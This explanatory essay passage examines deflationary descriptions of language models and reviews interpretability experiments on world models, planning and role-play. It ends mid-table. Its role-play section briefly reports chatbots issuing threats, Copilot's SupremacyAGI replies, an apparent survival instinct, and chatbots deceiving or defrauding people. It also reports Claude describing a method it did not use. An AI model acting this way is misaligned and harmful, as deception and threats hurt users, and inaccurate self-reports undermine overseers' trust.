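- At the algorithmic level, we describe the steps it takes and how it represents the information it works on.
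- At the implementational level, we describe the physical parts that carry out those steps.

A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can solve the same addition problem by different procedures. Saying that the child is "just doing addition" doesn't imply that she isn't carrying the one.

"It predicts the next token" specifies a problem, so it belongs at the computational level. "It kept track of what Sally believes" seems to belong at the algorithmic level, because it describes what the model represents on the way to its answer. Both can be true, just as "she is doing addition" and "she is carrying the one" can. A competing explanation at the same level as the mentalistic one is that the model matched the story to a familiar pattern without representing anyone's beliefs. People who hear "it just predicts the next token" as a rebuttal are probably reading this pattern-matching claim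 into it.

A similar problem affects the argument from training. Grzankowski and colleagues describe next-token prediction on a broad collection of text as an extremely general task that contains many specific ones. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can count as a logic exercise. A model trained on such examples might fail to learn logic, but the training itself is no reason to think it failed.

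Deflationists could answer that explanations at different levels still compete, because a complete lower-level explanation leaves the higher-level one with nothing to explain. Philosophers of mind call this the causal exclusion problem, and they usually discuss Jaegwon Kim's version of it. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water. The activity of her nerve cells is enough to move her arm. So either her thirst does nothing, or the movement has two sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. Some philosophers avoid the choice by saying that the thirst is the nerve activity. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many would rather accept two causes than deny that wanting something makes people reach for it. They quote Jerry Fodor's remark that if such things aren't literally true, "practically everything I believe about anything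 is false".

Causal exclusion is a poor argument for preferring "it predicts tokens" to "it has beliefs", however philosophers resolve the problem for people. Token prediction isn't the lowest level either. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the currents in the chips would leave nothing for token prediction to explain, so anyone who uses causal exclusion to rule out a model's beliefs must also rule out its predictions and human thirst. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the deflationist must either accept that this reasoning debunks human minds or explain why explanations at different levels compete in models but not in people. A deflationist might still take the second option and say that the woman's nerve cells add up to thirst because she has a body that needs water. The argument would then rest on a claim about what thirst requires rather than on the completeness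 of the lower-level explanation.

### Why stop at tokens?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber reach a similar conclusion by asking why nobody says that language models are just number crunchers. The steps in a model's computation are mostly linear algebra, so someone who wants the most hard-nosed description could leave out words and tokens entirely.

They answer that developers adjust a model's weights according to how well it predicts tokens, so "next-token predictor" correctly describes the purpose of the arithmetic. But developers adjust the weights again in later training, according to how well the model answers questions or gives advice. If training for a purpose justifies saying that the model predicts tokens, it should also justify saying that the model answers questions or gives advice. Anyone who prefers "it predicts tokens" to "it multiplies numbers" has already accepted that a higher-level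 description can be correct, and so needs a reason to reject descriptions at a still higher level.

They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, its makers turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Although it is widely used as a lubricant, there is little sign that the basic formula has been reworked for that purpose, so on their view it is still just a water displacer. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh, because their makers have reworked them for their new use.

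The argument works against "just", but it does little to show that a language model has a mind. Play-Doh is a toy even though it has no desires, and a deflationist can call a chatbot a question answerer and still deny that it believes its answers. The paper also criticises the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote that next-token prediction is what a language model does as "an engineering fact". In the same passage, however, Shanahan called it noteworthy that next-token prediction is sufficient for solving reasoning problems that the model has not seen before. This does not obviously rule out reasoning, since a process might be sufficient for solving such problems because it involves reasoning.

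Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that the slogan fails to explain differences between models. They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. A deflationist could correctly answer that the models had different training data, but that explanation already goes beyond the training objective. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber prefer a fairly modest explanation. They conclude that models are both next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices", meaning that the models have learned a web of associations between tokens.

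They compare the slogan to the gene's-eye view of evolution, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that this view poorly describes some cases, such as selfish genetic elements, which spread copies of themselves while damaging the genome that carries them. To understand these cases, biologists have to consider selection on both the gene and the genome, because the two pull in opposite directions. The paper doesn't give an equally clear case for language models, but Li and colleagues' finding that models trained with human feedback become worse at predicting what people write may be one. Training for good answers and training for good predictions pulled those models in different directions, so someone who looked only at prediction couldn't explain why the models got worse at it.

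### Is "it predicts tokens" the better explanation?

If the two explanations of the Sally answer do compete, the argument for the deflationary one is that it is more parsimonious. If we can explain the word "basket" without supposing that the model represents beliefs, we shouldn't suppose it. But parsimony decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts tokens" is much less informative than the other explanation.

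To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an experimenter rewrites the story so that a different character has a different kind of false belief. The model answers correctly with probability 0.2 if it relies on shallow matching and 0.8 if it has a general ability to track beliefs. The likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.2 = 4, measures how strongly a correct answer favours the general ability over shallow matching.

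| What we learn | Probability given shallow matching | Probability given general ability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the new version | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| The model fails the new version | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The model predicts tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To update on a result, we multiply the odds we started with by the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who gives the general ability a 10 per cent chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. If the model passes, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. A second pass on another new version would bring them to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, provided the two tests are independent. If the model had failed the first test, the sceptic's 10 per cent would have dropped to about 3 per cent. Learning that the model predicts tokens leaves the odds at 1 to 9, because it predicts tokens whether or not it has the general ability.

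For the same reason, the description doesn't help predict how the test will go. The sceptic should give the model a 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 probability of passing. An enthusiast who gives the general ability a 90 per cent chance should put that probability at 0.74. They agree that the model predicts tokens, but their forecasts differ because they disagree about how it does so.

Grzankowski and colleagues trace the prediction that a model will stumble when the story changes to the hypothesis of shallow matching, not to the deflationary explanation itself. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes the related point that if models produced equally plausible text whatever the context, their confidence and explanation length wouldn't shift systematically with the variable under study in its experiments. We can't tell from "it predicts tokens" whether to expect such a shift.

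Facts about the training data can be much more useful than the training objective. The Sally story is famous, so a model that only matches patterns would probably get the original version right. A correct answer to it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of a general ability, so the experimenter needs a new version. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that changing the characters' names may not be enough, and that there is no settled standard for how much novelty is enough.

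They conclude that explanations like "it predicts tokens" resemble explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which can account for any behaviour after the fact but can't predict it. This is a good reason not to treat "it predicts tokens" as a rival to "it tracks beliefs", but it doesn't count against deflationism in general. "It matches familiar patterns" also makes no mention of beliefs or desires, yet it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If a model keeps failing new versions of the test, shallow matching is the simpler and more accurate explanation. Even if the two hypotheses predicted every result equally well, parsimony would still be a reason to prefer the simpler one, although animal behaviour researchers have long disputed whether to assume the simpler one before seeing the results.

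### Reports of conscious experience

Deflationists have a much stronger case when a model claims to be conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues reject most arguments from superfluity but concede that this one plausibly meets the Competition condition. Developers train models on a lot of text in which people describe their feelings. This training seems to fully explain why a model can produce such descriptions, and that explanation competes with the suggestion that the model produces them because it feels something.

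Training competes with consciousness as an explanation of a model's output, but not with reasoning, probably because of what helps a model predict text. To complete an unfamiliar logic puzzle, a model has to get the answer right, and reasoning is one way to do that. To complete "When I heard the news, I felt", it needs to have learned what people write about their feelings, and it isn't clear how having feelings of its own would improve the prediction. A model trained on such text could be about as likely to describe experiences whether or not it had any, so the description would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

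If a traveller reads "I have a headache" aloud from a phrasebook, the phrasebook explains why they said it, so the words give a listener no reason to think the traveller has a headache. The traveller may still have one. Similarly, the argument from training removes a reason to think that a model is conscious, but it doesn't give a reason to think that the model isn't.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) keeps to this limit. It describes an "AI Consciousness Fallacy": treating evidence that a system can fill the role of a conscious subject as evidence that there is a subject having experiences. The paper accepts that first-person reports can be powerful evidence, and it leaves open whether engineers could build something conscious. Its deflationary argument is about what the reports show, and it doesn't depend on the claim that a model is just a next-token predictor.

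## What do "autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" claim about a model's workings, and what have experiments found?

Unlike "it predicts the next token", the phrases "autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" compare a language model to something simpler, so experiments can prove them wrong. Basic phone autocomplete suggests words that often follow the last few words typed, without working out what the message is about or how it will end. A parrot can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means. If language models work in either way, researchers who look inside them should find a lot of information about which words go together and very little about what the words describe.

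### What Bender and colleagues claimed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. The paper discussed models such as BERT and GPT-3 and was published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

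Bender and colleagues denied that a model's text is grounded in communicative intent, in a model of the world or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Researchers can test the claim about a model of the world by looking inside a language model, but communicative intent is harder to test this way. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues say that using software to steer a model towards certain topics or styles does not amount to communicative intent. They suggest telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which nobody could determine by examining a model's weights.

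Besides the argument from training history, they gave two grounds for saying that models don't understand language. Models that did well on tests of understanding did worse once researchers removed accidental cues from the test data. And languages pair forms with meanings, while a model's training data contains only forms. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something external to language, and understanding as recovering what a speaker intended to communicate. By these definitions, a model with an elaborate internal map of Texas might still not understand the word "Texas", because the map might have no suitable connection to the place. But such a map would be at least part of a model of the world.

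Bender and colleagues also attributed the output's apparent coherence to readers, who are so used to working out what a speaker means that they do it even when there is no speaker. This explains well why readers find intentions in a chatbot's replies. It doesn't explain why the sentences fit together well enough for readers to do so, which is what "stitching together" is supposed to explain.

### What would count as evidence?

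The idea behind both phrases is often called the surface statistics hypothesis. It holds that a model learns which pieces of text tend to occur together, without needing to represent what the text is about. The main rival hypothesis is that it learns a world model, an internal representation of the situation that it uses to produce answers. An intermediate position is that it learns many rules of thumb, each of which captures part of the situation and works for some tasks.

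| | Surface statistics | Rules of thumb | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What researchers should find inside** | Information about words and their patterns | Parts of the situation, enough for familiar tasks | The whole relevant situation |
| **What should happen if they change an internal representation of an unstated fact** | No systematic change in the answers | Suitable changes in some answers | Suitable changes in all answers that depend on the fact |
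| **How the model should cope with unusual inputs** | Badly, the further they are from familiar text | Unevenly | Well, if the same rules still apply |

Researchers look for such representations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They often use a probe, a simple program that learns to read a fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Interventions give better evidence of use. If an experimenter changes only the activations that seem to represent a fact, and the answer changes as it would if the fact were different, the model was probably using those activations.

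### The board behind a list of moves

Early evidence for world models came from Othello, a game where players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. They could read the state of the board from its activations using probes. When they altered the activations to represent a board with one disc flipped, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Learning only which moves tend to follow which would not explain this shift.

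Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that how well probes work on Othello models depends on whether the researcher describes the discs as black and white or as belonging to the player whose turn it is and to the opponent. So someone who says that a model "represents the board" has already chosen which description of the board to look for.

They designed a test that avoids this choice. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled examples, and then had it label other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that represents a game by its board should give those sequences the same label. On this measure, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained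 transformer was also worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

Yet the networks were good at predicting moves, and their top choice was legal about 90 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had learned enough of the board to find the legal moves, which is all their training rewarded.

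The earlier experiments still show that a network can use information about the board to choose moves, but this result shows that it may not use the same information when someone gives it a new task. That fits the rules-of-thumb position best. Knowing the training objective also helps here, because it correctly suggests which details of the board a network is likely to ignore.

### Orbits without gravity

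Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn about the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the truth exactly.

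They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers never recovered this law from the transformer's answers, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When they gave another system the true masses, velocities and positions and ran the same search on its answers, they recovered Newton's law every time.

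The orbit predictions alone were not enough to show whether the transformer understood gravity. Its failure to work out the force has more than one possible cause, and *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to the tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the transformer began training with no information about which bins were close together. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out the force.

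Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a transformer could see. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if they are close together in time.

| Positions the transformer could see | How well probes recovered the force (R²) | How well probes recovered the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
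|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer seems to have calculated something like Newton's gravitational force when it was given two positions in an orbit. When it was given 100, it seems to have fitted an ellipse to them and continued it. The ellipse-fitting version predicted orbits more accurately because it handled noise better.

These results come from probes, which show that the transformers encode the force or the ellipse, but not that they use it. An ellipse is a compact description that fits planets that weren't in the training data, so Liu and colleagues understate what ellipse-fitting achieves when they call it a way of "effectively memorizing the training distribution". Their speculation that it would fail in a stranger case, such as a planet that a rocket pushes off course, is probably right.

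So networks trained to predict a planet's next position can end up with inconsistent formulas for force, with ellipses or with something close to Newton's law, and all of them could truthfully be called predictors. The ellipses count as a "world model" if the term requires only a general description of the motion, but not if it requires the cause. Liu and colleagues require the cause, but they acknowledge that many researchers count any system that can simulate what happens next.

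### Does a model plan its rhymes?

These networks are small, and each learned a single subject. Some of the most detailed evidence about a deployed chatbot comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

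The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a particular concept. The researchers had expected the model to work roughly like a simple autocomplete, which would write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

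To check that the features mattered, they changed them:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words in the middle of the line so that they led to "habit".
- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.
- When they made the same kind of change at other positions in the text, it had no effect.

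For example, injecting "green" after a first line about moonlight produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature relates to the animal as well as the spelling.

The researchers call this planning. The change in the middle of the line supports that term in the sense that a representation of a later word helps determine the words leading up to it. A sceptic could object that every token affects the probabilities of later ones, so perhaps the activity at the line break merely makes "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line. But in that case, suppressing the activity should have changed only the last word. The result doesn't show that the model weighs up its options as a poet might, or that it wants the poem to rhyme.

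It's also unclear how often the model plans words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the planning in the others, or the model may sometimes improvise. They studied an approximate copy of the model made of easier-to-read parts, and report that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their examples prove that a mechanism exists but are a biased sample.

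Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect by another method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude a line ending in "night", which it completed with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme again changed too.

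### Steps that never appear in the text

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have reached the answer, Austin, by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by repeating a familiar association between the two cities. They found evidence that it did both in producing its answer. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

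In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to make the new features about six times as active as usual, so the experiment doesn't quite show how the model normally works. But the result is hard to explain if the model only stitches together forms it has seen, because the prompts in the three languages have few forms in common.

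Gurnee and colleagues developed a more general tool for finding unspoken steps, which they call the Jacobian lens. A transformer passes its activations through a series of layers, each of which updates them. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ for the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. The researchers can use J_ℓ to list the words that any set of activations tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one prompt.

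In one experiment, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the activations in the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged. Strengths of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", for instance, would become 1 and 5. The swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

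Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would simply insert a different number. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model had identified the animal before the number.

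A world model should also help answer more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about a country, an animal, a month or a number. When they swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Overall, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The swap succeeded much more often than we would expect if the model used only surface statistics, but rather less often than if it had a complete world model.

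### How much of the work is automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations they found to a global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The comparison is an interpretation too, and they don't claim that Claude shares the brain's full architecture or take a position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they had several rounds of discussion with Anthropic during the study, and that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

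Some results fit the autocomplete description quite well. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so continuing the text didn't depend on the representation that the model needed for answering questions about it.

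The researchers then removed the ten most active of these representations at every position, across a band of layers, but kept those of words the model was about to produce. Even the strongest version of this barely affected how well Claude answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a text was positive or negative, or found an answer in a passage. But accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an unspoken step, and Claude also became much worse at summarising, translating and decoding a simple cipher. Much of what Claude does, including most ordinary text prediction, therefore doesn't need the machinery that handles "spider" or "France".

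This automatic processing isn't necessarily simple, though. An Anthropic study that Scott Alexander cites examined how Claude predicts line breaks in a document whose lines are all about the same length. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line has used and whether the next word will fit. In Alexander's rough explanation on Astral Codex Ten, the model could use a separate dimension for each possible count, which would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line. A single dimension would be too imprecise. Claude uses six, in which the count traces out a spiral, and it compares the count with the expected line length by rotating one spiral against another.

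Gurnee and colleagues found that this count did not appear in their lens when Claude was only breaking lines, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When they asked Claude how long a line was, the count appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Even predicting a line break, a nearly pure case of autocomplete, involves counting.

Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through two parallel calculations. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

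The model also uses its memorised addition table when nobody has set it a sum. The researchers traced one case to a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When they swapped the table's entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had memorised the table, as sceptics would expect, but could apply it quite generally.

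### The argument from brittle performance

Many sceptics never look inside a model. They point out that it gets a problem right and then fails a slightly different version. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor might reasonably suspect that the student has memorised the answers. They set out the argument in three steps:

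1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. In 2024, the same group tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. This is what we would expect if next-token training leaves a lasting preference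 for probable text. It's less clear that it shows the models can't follow a procedure, since people who solve ciphers by hand also find it easier when the message makes sense.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be informative, but they raise four difficulties for using it.

A model may fail at a task even though it has the underlying ability. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired person who makes a grammatical slip still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model may fail because of how it receives its input, as when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry", or because the task makes some extra demand.

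People also make systematic mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less prone to the surgeon mistake, so the comparison shows only that occasional mistakes of this kind are compatible with reasoning. Constant mistakes would be much stronger evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

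The third difficulty is data contamination, where the model may have seen the test during training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a critic who suspects memorisation usually can't prove it. New questions help, as with the Sally story. But familiarity and wording affect people's scores too, so it would be unfair to require that they have no effect on a model's scores.

Finally, the argument depends on how narrowly we define a capacity such as belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when they encounter evidence against their beliefs, and if that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a model that lacks it has no beliefs. But even a chess computer may have beliefs if a belief is only whatever helps us predict a system's choices. A critic who uses the narrow definition will find failures that a defender considers irrelevant.

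These difficulties weaken the argument but don't make it useless, since its third step concludes only that we should lower our confidence. The orbit experiments show how researchers can deal with several of them. Vafa and colleagues said in advance what a Newtonian model would have to track, knew exactly what data their transformer had been given, and showed that a system with the right information could pass the test. Liu and colleagues found that the format of the transformer's input was partly to blame for its failure, as defenders say about "strawberry". But even with the input fixed, their transformers that were given a long history still fitted ellipses rather than computing forces, so the original failure was also partly a failure to learn the law.

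### What is left of each phrase?

If "autocomplete" means that a model picks each word to suit the words before it and represents nothing further ahead, the rhyme experiments show that the claim is false of at least some Claude models. One clear counterexample refutes a claim about everything a model does, although it doesn't show how common planning is. People who call a model "autocomplete" only to warn that it may fail in unfamiliar conditions have good evidence for the warning. Networks trained on prediction often learn only as much about a subject as prediction requires, some models do better when the right answer is also a likely sentence, and Claude can continue most texts without the representations it needs for multi-step questions.

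"Stochastic parrot" combines two claims, and experiments count more clearly against the first. "Haphazardly stitching together" forms is a poor description of a model that can apply an instruction from an English prompt to a Chinese word, or that reports a different capital, language and continent when someone swaps one internal representation. The second claim, that a model lacks "any model of the world", is too strong if a partial, patchy model counts. If a world model has to be a single consistent account that carries over to new tasks, the claim was correct for the orbit and Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues trained, and the Claude experiments don't show that it is wrong for chatbots.

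Experiments have barely addressed the claim about communicative intent. Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows how a model arrives at a number of legs, but not whether it intends to communicate anything to anyone. If intent requires someone to be accountable for the truth of the answer, whether a chatbot has it depends at least as much on the company that runs it as on the model's activations.

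## What does "it is only role-playing" assume?

Someone can accept that a language model plans its rhymes and still deny that it means what it says. People who call a chatbot's threats "only role-playing" are denying this. Unlike "autocomplete", the phrase leaves room for words such as "want" and "lie", as long as they describe a character the model is producing and not the model itself. It seems to assume three things:

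- There is a player distinct from the part.
- Pretended output differs from sincere output in some way that we could detect.
- The character's goals don't explain what the system does.

There is good evidence that models play characters, and researchers can sometimes distinguish a role a model takes on temporarily from what it otherwise represents as true. The claim that models are only role-playing is much harder to defend.

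### How the role-play account works

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) start with a base model, which can continue text about almost any kind of character. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer begins the conversation with a hidden prompt that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. When a user asks a question, the model plays the part of that assistant by producing what such an assistant would most plausibly say next.

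The conversation then adds to the description, so users can change the role the chatbot plays, sometimes without meaning to. Stories about love triangles are common in the training data, and a chatbot may slip into playing the rejected lover. Stories about machines that attack people to protect themselves are common too. Copilot's SupremacyAGI replies fit this account well, because the user's prompt supplied the character's name and the premise.

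Shanahan and colleagues admit that "role-play" wrongly suggests an actor who has studied one character in advance. They think a model is more like an improviser who hasn't settled who the character is. When a person thinks of an object for a game of twenty questions, they choose one and stick to it. A chatbot may not choose one at all, and may just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. It keeps a range of possible characters open in the same way, and each reply narrows that range. A model could commit to one choice by writing it down in a hidden monologue, which many of today's chatbots produce before they answer.

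Shanahan and colleagues also apply this account to deception. They argue that a chatbot can't literally lie or make an honest mistake, because it has no beliefs or intentions, but that it can play characters who do either. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. On their account, it is then playing someone who tries to tell the truth but has old information. If a fraudster prompts it to sell overpriced cars, it is playing a dishonest dealer.

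These descriptions lead to different predictions. If a user regenerates a reply many times, a model making things up should give answers with many different meanings, while one playing an honest character should keep giving the same answer. A dishonest character may be consistent with one listener but has to change its story for another. The dealer should lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator could expose the dealer by playing each buyer in turn.

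So the role-play account can be tested, at least in part. But these tests can only tell honest characters from dishonest ones, not playing a dishonest dealer from being one, because a human dealer would give himself away in the same way.

Shanahan and colleagues write that a chatbot's apparent instinct for survival is "merely role-play". But they warn readers not to take too much comfort from this, because a chatbot playing such a part could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. If a chatbot with email access tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, the victim loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

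### Anthropic's persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said it was unclear how well the role-play metaphor would apply after reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar idea to finished chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person talking to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. The paper compares language models to "actors or authors".

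The Assistant character was once barely defined. Understanding AI reports that ChatGPT's first system prompt began with little more than a statement that "Assistant" was a language model trained by OpenAI, and that the writer Nostalgebraist described a "void" at the centre of the character. Developers have since added detail. Anthropic, for example, uses "character training" to associate Claude with statements such as that it has a deep commitment to being good. Some of the Assistant's traits also seem to come from human characters in the training text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

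Shanahan and colleagues offer role-play as a way to avoid anthropomorphism. Marks and colleagues start from a similar view but recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology, presumably because we can predict a human-like character by asking what a person like that would do. They also recommend adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data, so that models have better characters to draw on. The claim that a model is playing a character can therefore support either more or less talk of beliefs and desires, depending on what else someone assumes.

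### "Only" compared with what?

Role-play is a human activity, so the phrase describes a model in terms of human psychology, just as "lied" does. A man who plays Macbeth knows that he isn't Macbeth, has beliefs and plans of his own, and can stop acting. We say he is only acting because we can compare the murder on stage with how he behaves when he isn't acting.

Shanahan and colleagues deny that a language model has anything like this. On their account, the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own and no authentic voice, so it is "role-play all the way down". But then "only" doesn't contrast role-play with anything else the model does. They say that a chatbot is also playing a part when it answers that Paris is the capital of France. Anyone who dismisses its threats because they are role-play should dismiss that answer for the same reason.

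One way to make sense of "only" is to compare models with people. The phrase would then mean that nothing a model says expresses a human-like belief. That claim covers all of a model's output, so it gives no special reason to dismiss the threats. Another way is to compare a temporary part with the model's usual behaviour. A chatbot would be only role-playing when told to be Charles Darwin, but not without that instruction. Researchers can test this version by running the same model with and without the part.

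### Does a model believe what its character says?

In 1882 Darwin would have said that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, and a model playing him will say so too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether such a model also comes to represent the claim as true.

They used ten historical figures and five invented character types from the same periods. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected. This let them separate the effect of playing the character from a general tendency to accept falsehoods. They then got models to adopt the characters through methods ranging from a simple prompt to further training, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

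To measure what the model represented as true, the researchers trained probes on its activations to tell true statements from false ones. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also wrote a claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

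Three kinds of training had quite different effects:

| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Stood by false claims when challenged | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
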